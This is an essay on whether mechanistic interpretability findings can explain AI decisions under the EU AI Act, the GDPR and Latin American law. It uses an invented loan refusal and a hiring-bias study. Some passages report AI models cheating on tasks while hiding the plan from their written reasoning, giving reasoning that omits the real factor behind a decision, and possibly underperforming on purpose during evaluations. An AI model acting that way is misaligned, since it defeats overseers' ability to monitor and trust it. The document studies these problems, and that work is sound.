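Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest explanation for an applicant to read. But training can make that reasoning less faithful without making it less convincing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning, but it still cheated at a significant rate. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. The researchers applied the penalty deliberately, so the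 experiment doesn't show how often written reasoning misleads in normal use. But it suggests that a provider who trains a model to write acceptable reasons may teach it to leave out unacceptable ones.

The table compares the rival methods on the same three qualities. Sovrano and colleagues gave the scores out of 5, which rank only the input-level methods.

| Evidence | Faithfulness | Completeness | Stability |
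|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention on a component | Good for the narrow claim tested, if the model stays in a realistic state | Low, since other pathways may exist | Depends on the comparison inputs and the measure |
| Circuit | Can reproduce the behaviour perfectly without being the only candidate | Partial in large models | Another analysis may find a different circuit |
| Autoencoder feature | Unproven without an intervention | Low, since each run misses some features | About half the features recurred almost always in GPT-2, fewer in some other tests |
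| SHAP | 5 out of 5 for exact calculations | 3 out of 5 | 4 out of 5 |
| Counterfactual (DiCE) | 5 for naming only real influences, 3 for not missing any | 3 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Written reasoning | Varies, and the reader can't tell | Can omit what mattered most | Training can change what the model discloses |

For a single rejected application, an input-level test will often be the better starting point because it is easy to run and the opposing party can repeat it. A mechanistic finding is most useful where such tests are inconclusive. For example, a test may show that the score changes with the applicant's first name, while the parties still disagree about whether the model uses the name as a proxy for sex or for nationality.

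### A proposal to make findings auditable

Courts often weigh disputed expert evidence, and they can usually measure it against professional standards. But mechanistic interpretability has no widely enforced standards for checking experiments. In June 2026, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposed a way to develop such standards.

The central idea is an online platform where researchers would post material that rarely gets into papers, including failed replications, small corrections and partial results. Reviewing would continue after publication. Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, debate them in public and revise them as methods change. Software would trace which assumptions each claim depends on and, if later work refuted one, mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. The idea is partly modelled on medicine and biology, where shared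 frameworks already govern how researchers grade clinical evidence and report certain genetic experiments.

The draft guidelines are still quite general. Researchers should test a method on a random model to see whether it yields apparent findings there too, report unfavourable cases, use interventions to confirm correlations, and check that features recur across training runs.

An imaginary audit shows how such checks could work. A hospital uses a model to mark patients' descriptions as urgent if they suggest a heart attack, and a study claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors fix the exact version of the model, inspect the test sentences and reproduce the main results. Everything looks sound until they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". They recalculate using the logit difference:

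Δℓ = *z*(urgent) − *z*(non-urgent)

Here *z* is the score the model gives each answer before it converts the scores into probabilities. Several components that had seemed important now have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors reject the central claim.

For example, suppose an intervention raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 40% and of "non-urgent" from 10% to 20%, while all other words become less likely. The study would report that the probability of "urgent" had doubled. But "urgent" is still twice as likely as "non-urgent", so the logit difference hasn't changed and the component hasn't influenced the choice between them.

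Critics could object that the field is too young for standards, or that a checklist would make weak studies look rigorous. In response, the proposal is for minimal guidelines that are open to revision, with a passed audit raising confidence in a study but not treated as conclusive. The practical obstacles are more serious. The platform doesn't yet have the users it depends on, and the paper doesn't specify who would govern and enforce the guidelines.

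### What an expert witness could say under questioning

Until such guidelines exist, an expert would have to defend each choice. The table lists questions the applicant's or the employer's lawyer might ask and the answers the research would support.

| Question | Defensible answer in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did this feature affect her score? | Yes, if suppressing it changed the score on her own application, and the result held for several comparison inputs and measures |
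| Does the feature stand for career breaks? | Probably, if it recurred across several autoencoders and responded to breaks described in different words and languages |
| Was it the only reason for the low score? | Nobody can establish that for a large model |
| Would another expert find the same thing? | Another expert could repeat the intervention, but might describe the circuit differently |
| Did the software ignore her sex? | The tests found no effect, but they can't exclude one through another pathway |
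| Could a simpler method have told us this? | Often yes, so the expert should have tried one and should report the result |

If the provider has updated the software since the rejection, a finding about the current version may not apply to the one that scored the applicant. The expert can repeat the test only if the provider has kept the old version, the application as the software received it, and any settings that affected the score.

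## Can a mechanistic finding explain a decision to the person affected?

A deployer that wants a mechanistic finding to count as an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act could argue as follows:

1. Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the main elements of its decision.
2. A mechanistic finding identifies a cause of the system's output.
3. A cause of the output is a main element of the decision.
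4. The deployer can describe that cause in plain words.
5. A deployer that does so has therefore met its duty.

An invented loan application helps test this argument. A bank lends only to people who score at least 600, and its software gives an applicant called Marta 572. When the provider reruns her application without one recorded late payment, she scores 606. When it leaves the payment in but switches off an internal feature that its engineers call "neighbourhood", she scores 603. The bank doesn't give the software her address, but it supplies a year of account entries, which mention local shops, cash machines and bus tickets.

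Marta missed the threshold by 28 points. The late payment lowered her score by 34 points and the feature lowered it by 31, so she would have got the loan if either one alone had been absent. Their combined effect may not add up to 65 points, and measuring it would require a run with both removed.

### What counts as a main element

The argument describes Article 86 correctly but incompletely. The deployer must also explain the system's role in the procedure, and the article refers to "elements" in the plural. A notice that mentioned only the neighbourhood feature would leave out the late payment, which mattered slightly more, and wouldn't tell Marta whether a person had looked at her application.

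Nor is it settled which facts are main elements. Besides the factors behind a decision, Hospes and colleagues include the data used and the weight of each main factor, because the weights can reveal discrimination. They cite a legal scholar, Hacker, who doubts that the right generally covers "feature salience", meaning which items of input data had the most influence. Even Hacker accepts that these items need explaining if they are among the main elements of the decision. ("Feature" here means an item of input data, not a pattern inside the network.)

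The European Parliament's version of the article required the deployer to explain the "main parameters" of the decision and the related input data. The final text has "main elements" and doesn't mention input data. Hospes and colleagues consider "elements" the broader word, because "parameters" suggests something technical. On their reading, a mechanistic finding could still qualify, but the legislators dropped the wording that suited it best. Hospes and colleagues also argue that deployers must still disclose the input data, since people can hardly exercise their rights without knowing which data the decision was based on.

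The CJEU could settle the question, but the first attempts to ask it have run into problems. A Sofia court asked it how to interpret Article 86(1) in a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer (Official Journal, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski rayonen sad (Bulgaria)*, 2025). The CJEU rejected a second request in the same dispute as manifestly inadmissible because it contained too little information (*Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025*, 2026). In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) concludes that neither the first Bulgarian request nor another case that raises Article 86 can succeed under that article yet.

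### When an employee weighs the score

Even if the engineers' tests were sound and the feature did lower Marta's score, that doesn't yet explain the bank's decision. If the bank automatically refuses everyone below 600, whatever lowered her score also caused the refusal. But if a loan officer may approve people with lower scores, and she refused Marta because Marta's job contract ends in March, the feature would explain the score of 572 and perhaps nothing about the refusal.

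One reply is that a score can itself be a decision. Hospes and colleagues say the main elements of a decision include preliminary decisions that determine it, such as sorting people into target groups. The CJEU's SCHUFA ruling, which the German consumer federation vzbv (2026) also cites, supports this reply for scores that largely determine whether someone gets a contract.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this approach in October 2026, in four cases brought by people who wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that SCHUFA won its appeals but lost much of the argument. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score decided that a bank or shop would not deal with the person. If it did, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each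 other. The types include past payment defaults, length of credit history and, in some circumstances, address data.

The objection therefore limits the argument without defeating it. The bank can ask whether the officer would still have refused Marta if the score had been 603. The officer may not know, but the bank's records could show how she treated similar applicants who scored just above 600. If she nearly always approved them, the neighbourhood feature was probably a main element of the decision, despite her note about the job contract.

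### A cause without a justification

Suppose the bank tells Marta that its software marked her down for her neighbourhood. She now knows a cause of the refusal, but not why her neighbourhood should count against her. Someone who thinks an explanation should justify a decision will say the bank hasn't yet explained the refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which introduced counterfactual explanations into this debate, treats a fact as explaining a belief if the person holding it would give it up were the fact false. In the paper's example, somebody considers another person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief but doesn't justify it at all.

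But a person who wants to contest a decision has particular reason to learn of such a cause. If a lender relied on star signs, the customer would need to know that, and a respectable reason the lender thought of afterwards would only make the decision harder to contest. The CJEU's phrase "actually applied" supports this reply. The bank should therefore state the cause and add its justification if it has one. The lack of a justification would be Marta's strongest argument against the decision.

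### Disputing an inference

Marta can check whether she paid late and have the record corrected if it is wrong, but she can't check or correct a feature, which is a pattern of activity in a network she will never see. The feature's name is only the engineers' summary of what seems to activate it. So the bank may be able to describe the cause in plain words without giving her anything she can dispute.

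This objection is too strong, because correcting data is only one way to contest a decision. Once the bank explains that its software inferred where she lives and marked her down for it, Marta can answer in at least three ways. She may say that she has moved, so the inference is wrong. She may argue that her neighbourhood is a poor guide to whether she repays her debts, or that using it is unlawful. According to datenrecht.ch's commentary on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the right of access should let people check whether an organisation is processing their data lawfully, as well as whether the data are correct.

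The bank has to phrase the finding so that these answers are possible. Marta cannot use "Feature 18,204 had an activity of 3.1", but "Our software inferred the area where you live" is a claim about her that may be false. The translation loses detail, and it can be wrong if the engineers misunderstood the feature. Still, a statement about herself is much more useful to an affected person than one about the network.

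### A proxy that other methods may miss

The best argument for mechanistic findings is that they may expose a proxy for a protected trait that input-level methods miss. If most people in Marta's district belong to an ethnic minority, a penalty for living there could disadvantage that minority even though the software has no data on ethnicity.

SHAP, the method that divides a score among the inputs, could miss this. It expresses a score as the average score plus a contribution from each item of input data. With invented figures for Marta, and an average score of 640, the sum might be:

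572 = 640 − 33 (late payment) − 12 (debts) − 8 (short credit history) + 13 (income) − 28 (account entries)

The last figure combines 240 entries, none of which lowered the score by more than half a point. If the bank ranks entries individually by importance, none of these will appear near the top. If it groups them, they come second, but Marta still can't tell whether this part of the reduction came from her spending, her employer or her neighbourhood.

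An analyst who suspected that neighbourhood was acting as a proxy could test this without looking inside the model, by replacing every local place name with one from another district and rerunning the software. Input-level methods like this can find the proxy, but somebody has to think of it first, and a mechanistic finding can suggest it. Similarly, descriptions of a model's activations led researchers at Anthropic to a fault in its training data.

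It is unclear how often this would happen with real lending software. Any competent auditor of a credit model would arguably check for geography at the start, so the case for looking inside the model is stronger for proxies that nobody expects, although a search for features can miss those too. The finding also doesn't prove discrimination by itself. Proving it would require data on many applicants showing that the feature lowers scores for one group more than for others.

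### Counterfactual explanations

In 2017, Wachter and her co-authors proposed counterfactual explanations as an alternative to opening the "black box". They saw several obstacles to a right to an explanation of a system's internal logic. They believed the GDPR contained no binding right of this kind, and that such a right would apply only in limited cases even if it existed. Complex systems were also hard to explain, the explanations might mean little to ordinary people, and companies wanted to protect their secrets.

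The CJEU has since found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, but it also suggested something very like the solution proposed in "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box". The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement of the score and the values of the variables that led to it, followed by different values for those variables and the score they would have produced, with everything else unchanged. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he earned £45,000.

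For any refusal, many such counterfactuals are true. In their account, the ideal one changes as little as possible, but they recommend giving people several different ones where that would be more informative. The choice should also depend on what a person can change. Marta can't undo a late payment, so she can't use the counterfactual about it next time, except perhaps by waiting until the record expires.

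Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result in future. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the system's internal logic. They would also give everyone counterfactuals, after favourable decisions as well as refusals, and whether or not a human was involved in the decision.

Marta's case both supports and weakens their argument. The counterfactual about the late payment would help her contest the refusal only if the record is wrong. She would learn nothing from it about the effect of her neighbourhood, which may be a better reason to contest the refusal. But their definition allows several variables to change at once, so the bank could also tell her what she would have scored if all her account entries had come from another district. That would be an ordinary counterfactual about her data, and an outsider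 could check it by rerunning the software.

The provider could use the mechanistic finding to choose which counterfactual to test, then report the result in the notice. The notice could describe a change in Marta's own circumstances, such as "if you had shopped and travelled in another district", because she can't picture or verify a change to the software, such as "with the feature switched off".

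### Explanation cards

An explanation card, which states how far a reader can rely on an explanation, could make such a notice safer to use. Günther and colleagues want the provider, not the reader, to work out which conclusions the explanation justifies.

Their mathematics is fairly simple. Let *f* be the scoring function and *t* the threshold, here 600. Marta's file is *x*₀, with *f*(*x*₀) < *t*, and the file without the late payment is *x*ᶜ, with *f*(*x*ᶜ) ≥ *t*. A card for a counterfactual can report three properties:

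- **Stability of the counterfactual:** every file within a stated range around *x*ᶜ also reaches the threshold.
- **Stability around the input:** every file within a stated range around *x*₀ fails, but passes after the same change.
- **Monotonicity:** a larger change in the same direction also leads to approval.

A counterfactual with neither kind of stability is provably uninformative about how the software behaves, and monotonicity alone doesn't fix this. The size of the range also matters because, as the card shows, a counterfactual that holds only for tiny changes would be useless to most people.

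The stability of the counterfactual matters in practice for Marta because she would have passed by only 6 points without the late payment, so a slightly lower income or a new debt might have led to a refusal anyway. Testing stability around the input would help her contest the decision, since it would show whether the software refuses similar people for the same single late payment.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, using the example of a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. For one patient, a standard SHAP plot suggests that the predicted risk rises with age. But the prediction falls when the researchers raise only the patient's age, because changing the age also changes the contributions of the other inputs. The card adds a band to the plot to show how far the prediction can actually move. If the band is very wide, the doctor knows not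 to draw conclusions from the plot.

Software could produce such cards from text templates. The researchers suggest that a provider could supply them under Article 13, and the deployer could use them to write its explanation under Article 86. They leave it to future work to test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings.

A mechanistic finding can be treated the same way. The researchers' cards cover only counterfactuals and SHAP for tabular data, and the researchers stress that each method and each audience needs its own card. A card for the neighbourhood feature should state what kinds of account entry activate it, whether it also lowers the scores of similar applicants, and that other parts of the software may respond to where people live.

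### Three notices for the same refusal

The bank would write a different letter with each method. All three drafts assume an automatic refusal and begin with the same two sentences about the system's role.

The counterfactual, with a short card attached, would yield:

> Our software gave you a score of 572, and we lend only to people who score 600 or more. No employee took part in the decision. Your record shows one late payment. Without it, you would have scored 606 and we would have approved the loan. That is only just above our minimum, so a lower income or a new debt could still have led to a refusal.

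From the input ranking, the bank would write:

> Our software gave you a score of 572, and we lend only to applicants who score 600 or more. No employee took part in the decision. Compared with an average applicant, you lost the most points for a late payment (33), your existing debts (12) and your short credit history (8).

The mechanistic finding would produce something less comfortable for the bank:

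> Our software gave you a score of 572, and we lend only to applicants who score at least 600. No employee took part in the decision. We do not give the software your address, but it inferred the area where you live from your account entries and lowered your score because of that area. Without this inference, you would have scored 603 and we would have approved the loan.

The table compares these letters with the European and Brazilian requirements. Because the refusal is automatic, Article 86 may add nothing here to the right that the GDPR already gives.

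| Requirement | Counterfactual | Input ranking | Mechanistic finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main elements (Article 86) | Late payment only | Late payment and two lesser factors, but not the area | Area only |
| Accurate | True, but omits a decisive factor | Correct figures, but omits a decisive factor | True if the label is right, but omits a decisive factor |
| Intelligible | Yes | Mostly, though the points invite misreading | Yes, if the bank avoids technical terms |
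| Usable to contest | Only if the payment record is wrong or shouldn't count | She can check three facts | She can dispute the inference, its relevance and its lawfulness |
| Simple language about the result (Brazil, Article 7) | Yes | Probably | Yes, in this wording |

None of the letters is good enough alone. The counterfactual is the easiest to follow and the mechanistic finding gives Marta the most to use in contesting the decision, but each names only one of the two factors that made the difference. The ranking comes closest to what the German court requires of SCHUFA because it shows the relative weight of different types of data, but only if the bank includes the account entries as a group.

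The ranking is also the easiest to misread. Its figures compare Marta with an average applicant and don't predict what a change would do, but she may think that paying off her debts would gain her 12 points. Even for the late payment, the ranking shows 33 points, when she would have gained 34.

All three letters concern Marta's own case, as the CJEU requires. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), repeated this requirement in a letter to the trade association for credit agencies. A bank that sent every customer the same list of features would therefore not meet the requirement, however carefully its engineers had identified those features.

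The bank could do better by combining the findings:

> Our software gave you a score of 572, and we lend only at 600 or above. No employee took part in the decision. Two things lowered your score: a late payment on your record and the area where you live, which the software inferred from your account entries. Without either one, we would have approved the loan. You can ask us to correct the record, tell us why the area should not count, or have an employee reconsider your application.

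This letter contains a mechanistic finding, but Marta doesn't need to know that. The letter probably meets the CJEU's three requirements, provided that no third factor was equally important. The finding therefore doesn't discharge the duty by itself, contrary to the original argument. But if it reveals a main element that the bank would otherwise have left out, the bank's duty includes stating that element.

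### Whether the laws cover Marta's loan

The letters matter only if a law entitles Marta to one. The EU AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, although Hospes and colleagues note an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Once Article 86 takes full effect, it will therefore cover an officer's decision to refuse a loan on the basis of a score.

The Brazilian bill would suit a mechanistic finding better in one respect, because Marta could ask about her score of 572 itself, even if an officer had made the decision. But the Senate's text doesn't name credit scoring as high-risk, so Article 7's rule on simple language might not apply to her. She could still use Brazil's data protection law to ask for the "criteria and procedures" behind an automatic refusal. A penalty for living in a particular area is surely a criterion, even if nobody intended the software to use it.

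In Chile, the AI bill seems to give her no right to an explanation, whether or not it covers credit, but the new data protection law will help her from October 2027. Until then, the finding could instead help her show that the bank broke the law. The 1999 law lets lenders assess risk only from information about unpaid debts, so the mechanistic letter would be close to an admission by the bank. The counterfactual letter would make the bank's decision look lawful, since a late payment may well count as permitted information.

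Argentina's rule covers credit decisions like any others, but only if the decision was fully automated and seriously harmed her. All three letters are plain enough for the rule. The mechanistic letter gives the most information about the logic applied, because it describes a step the software took to get from her data to her score. A law on algorithms in the public sector would not cover a private bank.

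### When the finding contradicts the bank's letter

Now suppose that the bank has already written to Marta, giving the late payment as the only reason, and that the engineers find the neighbourhood feature a month later. With the original figures, the letter was incomplete but not false. The case is harder if Marta would have scored 574 without the late payment, rather than the 606 in the original example, and would still have scored 603 with the feature switched off. The bank would then know that the reason in its letter made almost no difference.

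CK, the Austrian phone customer, faced a similar contradiction, and the CJEU required an explanation of the "actual" profiling, in a passage BEUC quotes. The bank can't meet that requirement by describing a reasonable calculation that didn't produce the result. If Marta has asked for an explanation under the GDPR, a false answer doesn't fulfil her request, even if the bank believed it when it sent the letter.

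The bank should therefore write to her again, withdrawing the late payment as the main reason, stating that the software inferred her neighbourhood and lowered her score because of it, and offering to have an employee reconsider the application without that score. Neither the GDPR's article on access nor Article 86 expressly requires a deployer to correct an earlier explanation on its own initiative, so a bank might wait for her to ask again. That would be a poor reading of a right meant to let her contest the decision, because she has no reason to ask again while she believes the first letter.

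If a loan officer made the decision, both accounts may be true. The officer may have refused Marta because of the late payment, without knowing what produced the score of 572. Under Article 86, the bank should report both, since the officer's reason is an element of the decision and the score's hidden basis is part of the system's role. The bank shouldn't present the officer's reason as an explanation of the score.

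An uncertain finding is harder to communicate. If the engineers have run the test once and aren't sure what the feature responds to, a confident second letter could be as wrong as the first. The bank could instead tell Marta that its earlier explanation may be incorrect, that the provider is investigating whether her neighbourhood affected the score, and that an employee will decide her application in the meantime. All of this would be true, though it wouldn't fully explain the decision.

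The bank may prefer to withhold the finding as a trade secret. The German judgments make that difficult, because the court rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. Under the CJEU's ruling, the bank would have to show the finding to the data protection authority or a court and let them decide. The Datenschutzbehörde warns that it can fine organisations that breach the duty to inform or refuse to cooperate. It adds that a fine is possible even if the organisation did not know which rule it was breaking, as long as it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. A bank that repeated the late-payment explanation with the engineers' report on file would have little defence.

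That gives banks an incentive not to examine their software, because a bank with no results can't be caught contradicting them. The CJEU has held that complexity doesn't excuse a controller from explaining what it actually did. But a customer like Marta can rely on that ruling only if she has reason to suspect that the first letter was wrong.

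## Can mechanistic findings serve deployers and public authorities?

Deployers and public authorities mostly want to know how a system behaves in general, and many can hire people who understand technical evidence. Mechanistic findings should therefore suit the interpretation and documentation duties better than the explanation duty. The best evidence for this so far comes from research on hiring.

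### A hidden bias in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether language models treat job applicants differently because of their race or sex. They gave each model a real CV from an IT worker and asked whether to interview the candidate, then asked again with a different name and pronoun on the same CV. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination.

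When the prompt contained little else, these instructions kept the bias close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and text from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates for the two groups now differed by up to 12 percentage points. With text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

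Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference. EU discrimination law also protects men and white people, so the direction of the bias would not make it lawful.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. On 63 CVs examined closely, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same CV, partly citing the fact that most of his experience was in government and the military.

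Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. They ran each model on artificial texts that signalled a person's race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group. They then calculated a direction for race and another for sex by taking the difference between two groups' averages and adjusting for how much each activation normally varies. These directions are features in the sense used for sparse autoencoders, but the researchers found them by starting from a known concept.

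While the model assessed a CV, they changed each activation *v* as follows:

*v′* = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *u* is the direction, *v*·*u* measures how far the activation lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose texts about Black people average 4 on the race direction and texts about white people average 2. The midpoint is 3, so the edit sets every activation to 3 along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit for both race and sex, at every token and in every layer.

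The edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the CV gave no name but mentioned a college. Before the edit, models favoured members of alumni networks from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The models were probably not responding mainly to the prestige or region a college can signal, because an edit for race would then not have reduced the gap much.

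The table shows the edit's side effects on the four edited models. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted with a simple prompt | Candidates accepted with a realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 86.9%, 85.5% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 95.2%, 94.9% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 92.8%, 94.6% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
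| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 85.6%, 84.9% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes with realistic prompts mainly to correcting the bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing its 12-point gap by raising only the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate would have increased the overall rate by 6 points, but the overall rate rose by 13.5. The edit probably also made this model less strict, and an employer would want to know that before using it.

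The study has other limits. It compares only Black with white candidates and men with women, so it doesn't measure bias based on age, disability or pregnancy. Most prompts had no detailed job description. The models are now more than a year old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The researchers used interpretability to remedy the bias, but they discovered it by comparing pairs of CVs, which requires no access to a model's internals.

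### What the result would add to a provider's file

The AI Act's most specific duty on bias is in Article 10, which requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases and take measures against them. The edit changes the model's activity rather than its data, so it fits better under Article 9, which requires providers to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and adopt measures to address them. A provider of hiring software could use pairs of CVs to measure the risk, apply the edit, and measure again.

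Those measurements also belong in the technical file, because Annex IV requires the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", together with signed and dated test reports. The file could then explain why the provider expects the improvement to last when a customer writes a new prompt. The edit removes much of the information about race that the model could use, whereas an instruction only tells the model to ignore race. This is a good reason for some confidence but not a guarantee, since *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* lists poor performance on unfamiliar inputs as a known weakness of methods that alter activations. The provider should therefore state which kinds of prompt it tested.

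The behavioural tests provide the most valuable information for the instructions for use. The provider could warn employers that adding a description of the company's culture may introduce bias, and that deleting names from CVs won't prevent it if the CVs still list colleges. The only thing employers need to know about the model's internals is that the edit covers race and sex and no other trait, so a diagram of the directions would not help them.

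The study is most troubling for human oversight. A recruiter supervising the system under Article 14 will find the model's reasoning about Todd Baker sensible, because she never sees what the model wrote about the same CV under another name. The reasoning could even make her less likely to intervene.

A provider could help her more by running each application with and without the edit and flagging those where the decision changes. She would then know which rejections to review without having to understand the method. This would take roughly one extra run per application. Rerunning each application with a different name would be simpler, but it could miss bias triggered by a college or hobby.

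Impact assessments need information before anyone uses the system. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies, lenders and some other deployers must identify the risks to particular groups, taking into account what the provider has told them. A private employer normally has no such duty, but it may need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, for which Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the provider's instructions. The Brazilian bill gives the provider a similar task. For any of these assessments, the hiring study suggests that a provider's finding of no bias may not hold for a particular customer. The bias in that study depended on text that the customer would write, so deployers should repeat the test with their own prompts.

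A mechanistic finding would be especially useful here if it could predict a bias that had not yet appeared. To explore this, Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to rank features by their estimated effect on a model's yes-or-no decision in simple tests, then checked how many of the top features concerned race or sex. Models with more of these features tended to become more biased in realistic tests. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so they warn that the pattern could result from selective choices. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. An authority shouldn't yet accept such a prediction in place of a test.

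Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability research should lead to concrete actions, beat standard alternatives and avoid damaging a model's other abilities. The edit mostly meets these criteria, since it worked where four instructions had failed. But this is one study, and few other results are as close to being usable in a provider's compliance file.

### What the Code of Practice requires for the most capable models

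The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any other EU document to calling for mechanistic evidence. Its chapter on models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is voluntary and gives developers one way to meet their duties under Article 55. The experts who led the drafting assumed that those duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

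The chapter lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk that developers must consider. But the examples of evaluation methods in Measure 3.2 don't include interpretability. Leaving it out is sensible because the Code mainly describes results that developers should achieve, and no interpretability method is reliable enough yet to be the required way of achieving them.

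Under Appendix 3.4, the teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including, "as appropriate", to its activations and gradients. Gradients show how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly. With this access, evaluators could train probes and roughly estimate which features matter. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a developer could argue that a minor update to an old model doesn't justify such deep access.

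Independent evaluators must receive adequate access on the same terms. A developer doesn't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists these rules alongside its comparison of the external testing of models from eight companies.

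Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is probably enough time to train a probe or run interventions, but it may be too short for evaluators who have to label a model's features from scratch. This is a good reason for developers to share any interpretability tools they already have.

Mechanistic findings could help evaluators most with two problems that the Code describes:

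- **Deception during tests.** Developers must minimise the risk that a model misleads its evaluators, for instance by performing badly on purpose. Behaviour alone may not reveal this, and Karvonen and Marks make the same point about bias. If a model recognises a fairness test, its answers may not show how it treats real applicants.
- **Unreliable reasoning.** The Code suggests that developers can support the validity of an evaluation with reasoning traces that are "representative" of the model's inner workings. The hiring study found traces that left out a factor that changed the decision. Evaluators who have the activations could check whether a trace omits something important.

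A third use is in investigating serious incidents, which developers who follow the Code must report. These include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident and must contain a root cause analysis that covers the factors behind the model's output. The Code gives inputs and failed safeguards as examples of these factors, so a developer can comply without looking inside the model. But inputs and safeguards may not explain much if the same input produces harmful output only occasionally.

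The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* refers to Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security Chapter for the documentation rules specific to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least 10 years after the model's release, and give it to the AI Office on request. If they rely on an innovative method to comply with the Code, they must also be able to justify that choice. A developer that used interpretability to argue that its model was safe would therefore have to defend the method as well as the conclusion.

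### Who owes the explanation and who holds the weights

None of these access rules helps an employer, even though the employer must answer a rejected applicant under Article 86. An employer that uses GPT-4o to screen CVs can reach the model only through OpenAI's interface. The employer could repeat the test with pairs of CVs, but it couldn't find the race direction or apply the edit. Karvonen and Marks edited only the four models with public weights.

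Under the AI Act, an employer who sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants may be treated differently from one who buys finished hiring software. Under Article 25, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The employer could therefore have to write the instructions and the technical file and handle the risk management itself.

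In return, the original provider must cooperate by supplying technical documentation, disclosing the system's known limitations and failures, and giving "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The 2026 amendments spelled out these points. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do in a single sentence in its terms of use.

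The employer might then rely on Article 25(4), which covers written agreements between providers and their suppliers. It has no exception for suppliers who prohibit high-risk uses, so a court would have to decide whether the exception in paragraph 2 applies anyway. The supplier's argument seems stronger where the employer knowingly ignored the terms, since the exception would otherwise have little effect.

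An employer that buys finished software has no comparable right, because Article 25(4) covers only the relationship between the provider and its suppliers. The employer gets the instructions for use and whatever else it negotiates.

The table compares what deployers and authorities can demand. The entries for Brazil and Chile include bills that could still change.

| Jurisdiction | What the deployer can demand from the provider | What an authority can demand |
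|---|---|---|
| EU | Instructions for use, and anything else in the contract | All information needed to demonstrate conformity, and logs under the provider's control |
| Brazil | Information, assistance and technical access reasonably expected for the duties in Article 18 of the bill | The impact assessment under the bill, and an audit for discrimination under the LGPD if a firm pleads secrecy |
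| Chile | "Transparency mechanisms" under the 2024 text, which may resemble the EU's instructions for use | Records, under the 2024 text |
| Argentina | Nothing specific to AI, only what the contract provides | Documents, programs and other material about the processing of personal data, under Law 25.326 |

If tests and documents prove insufficient, Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority obtain the source code of a high-risk system. This may be of little use for a neural network, since the code doesn't include the weights. Article 92 is broader and lets the Commission request access to general-purpose models through interfaces or "further appropriate technical means", which could plausibly include reading the model's activations.

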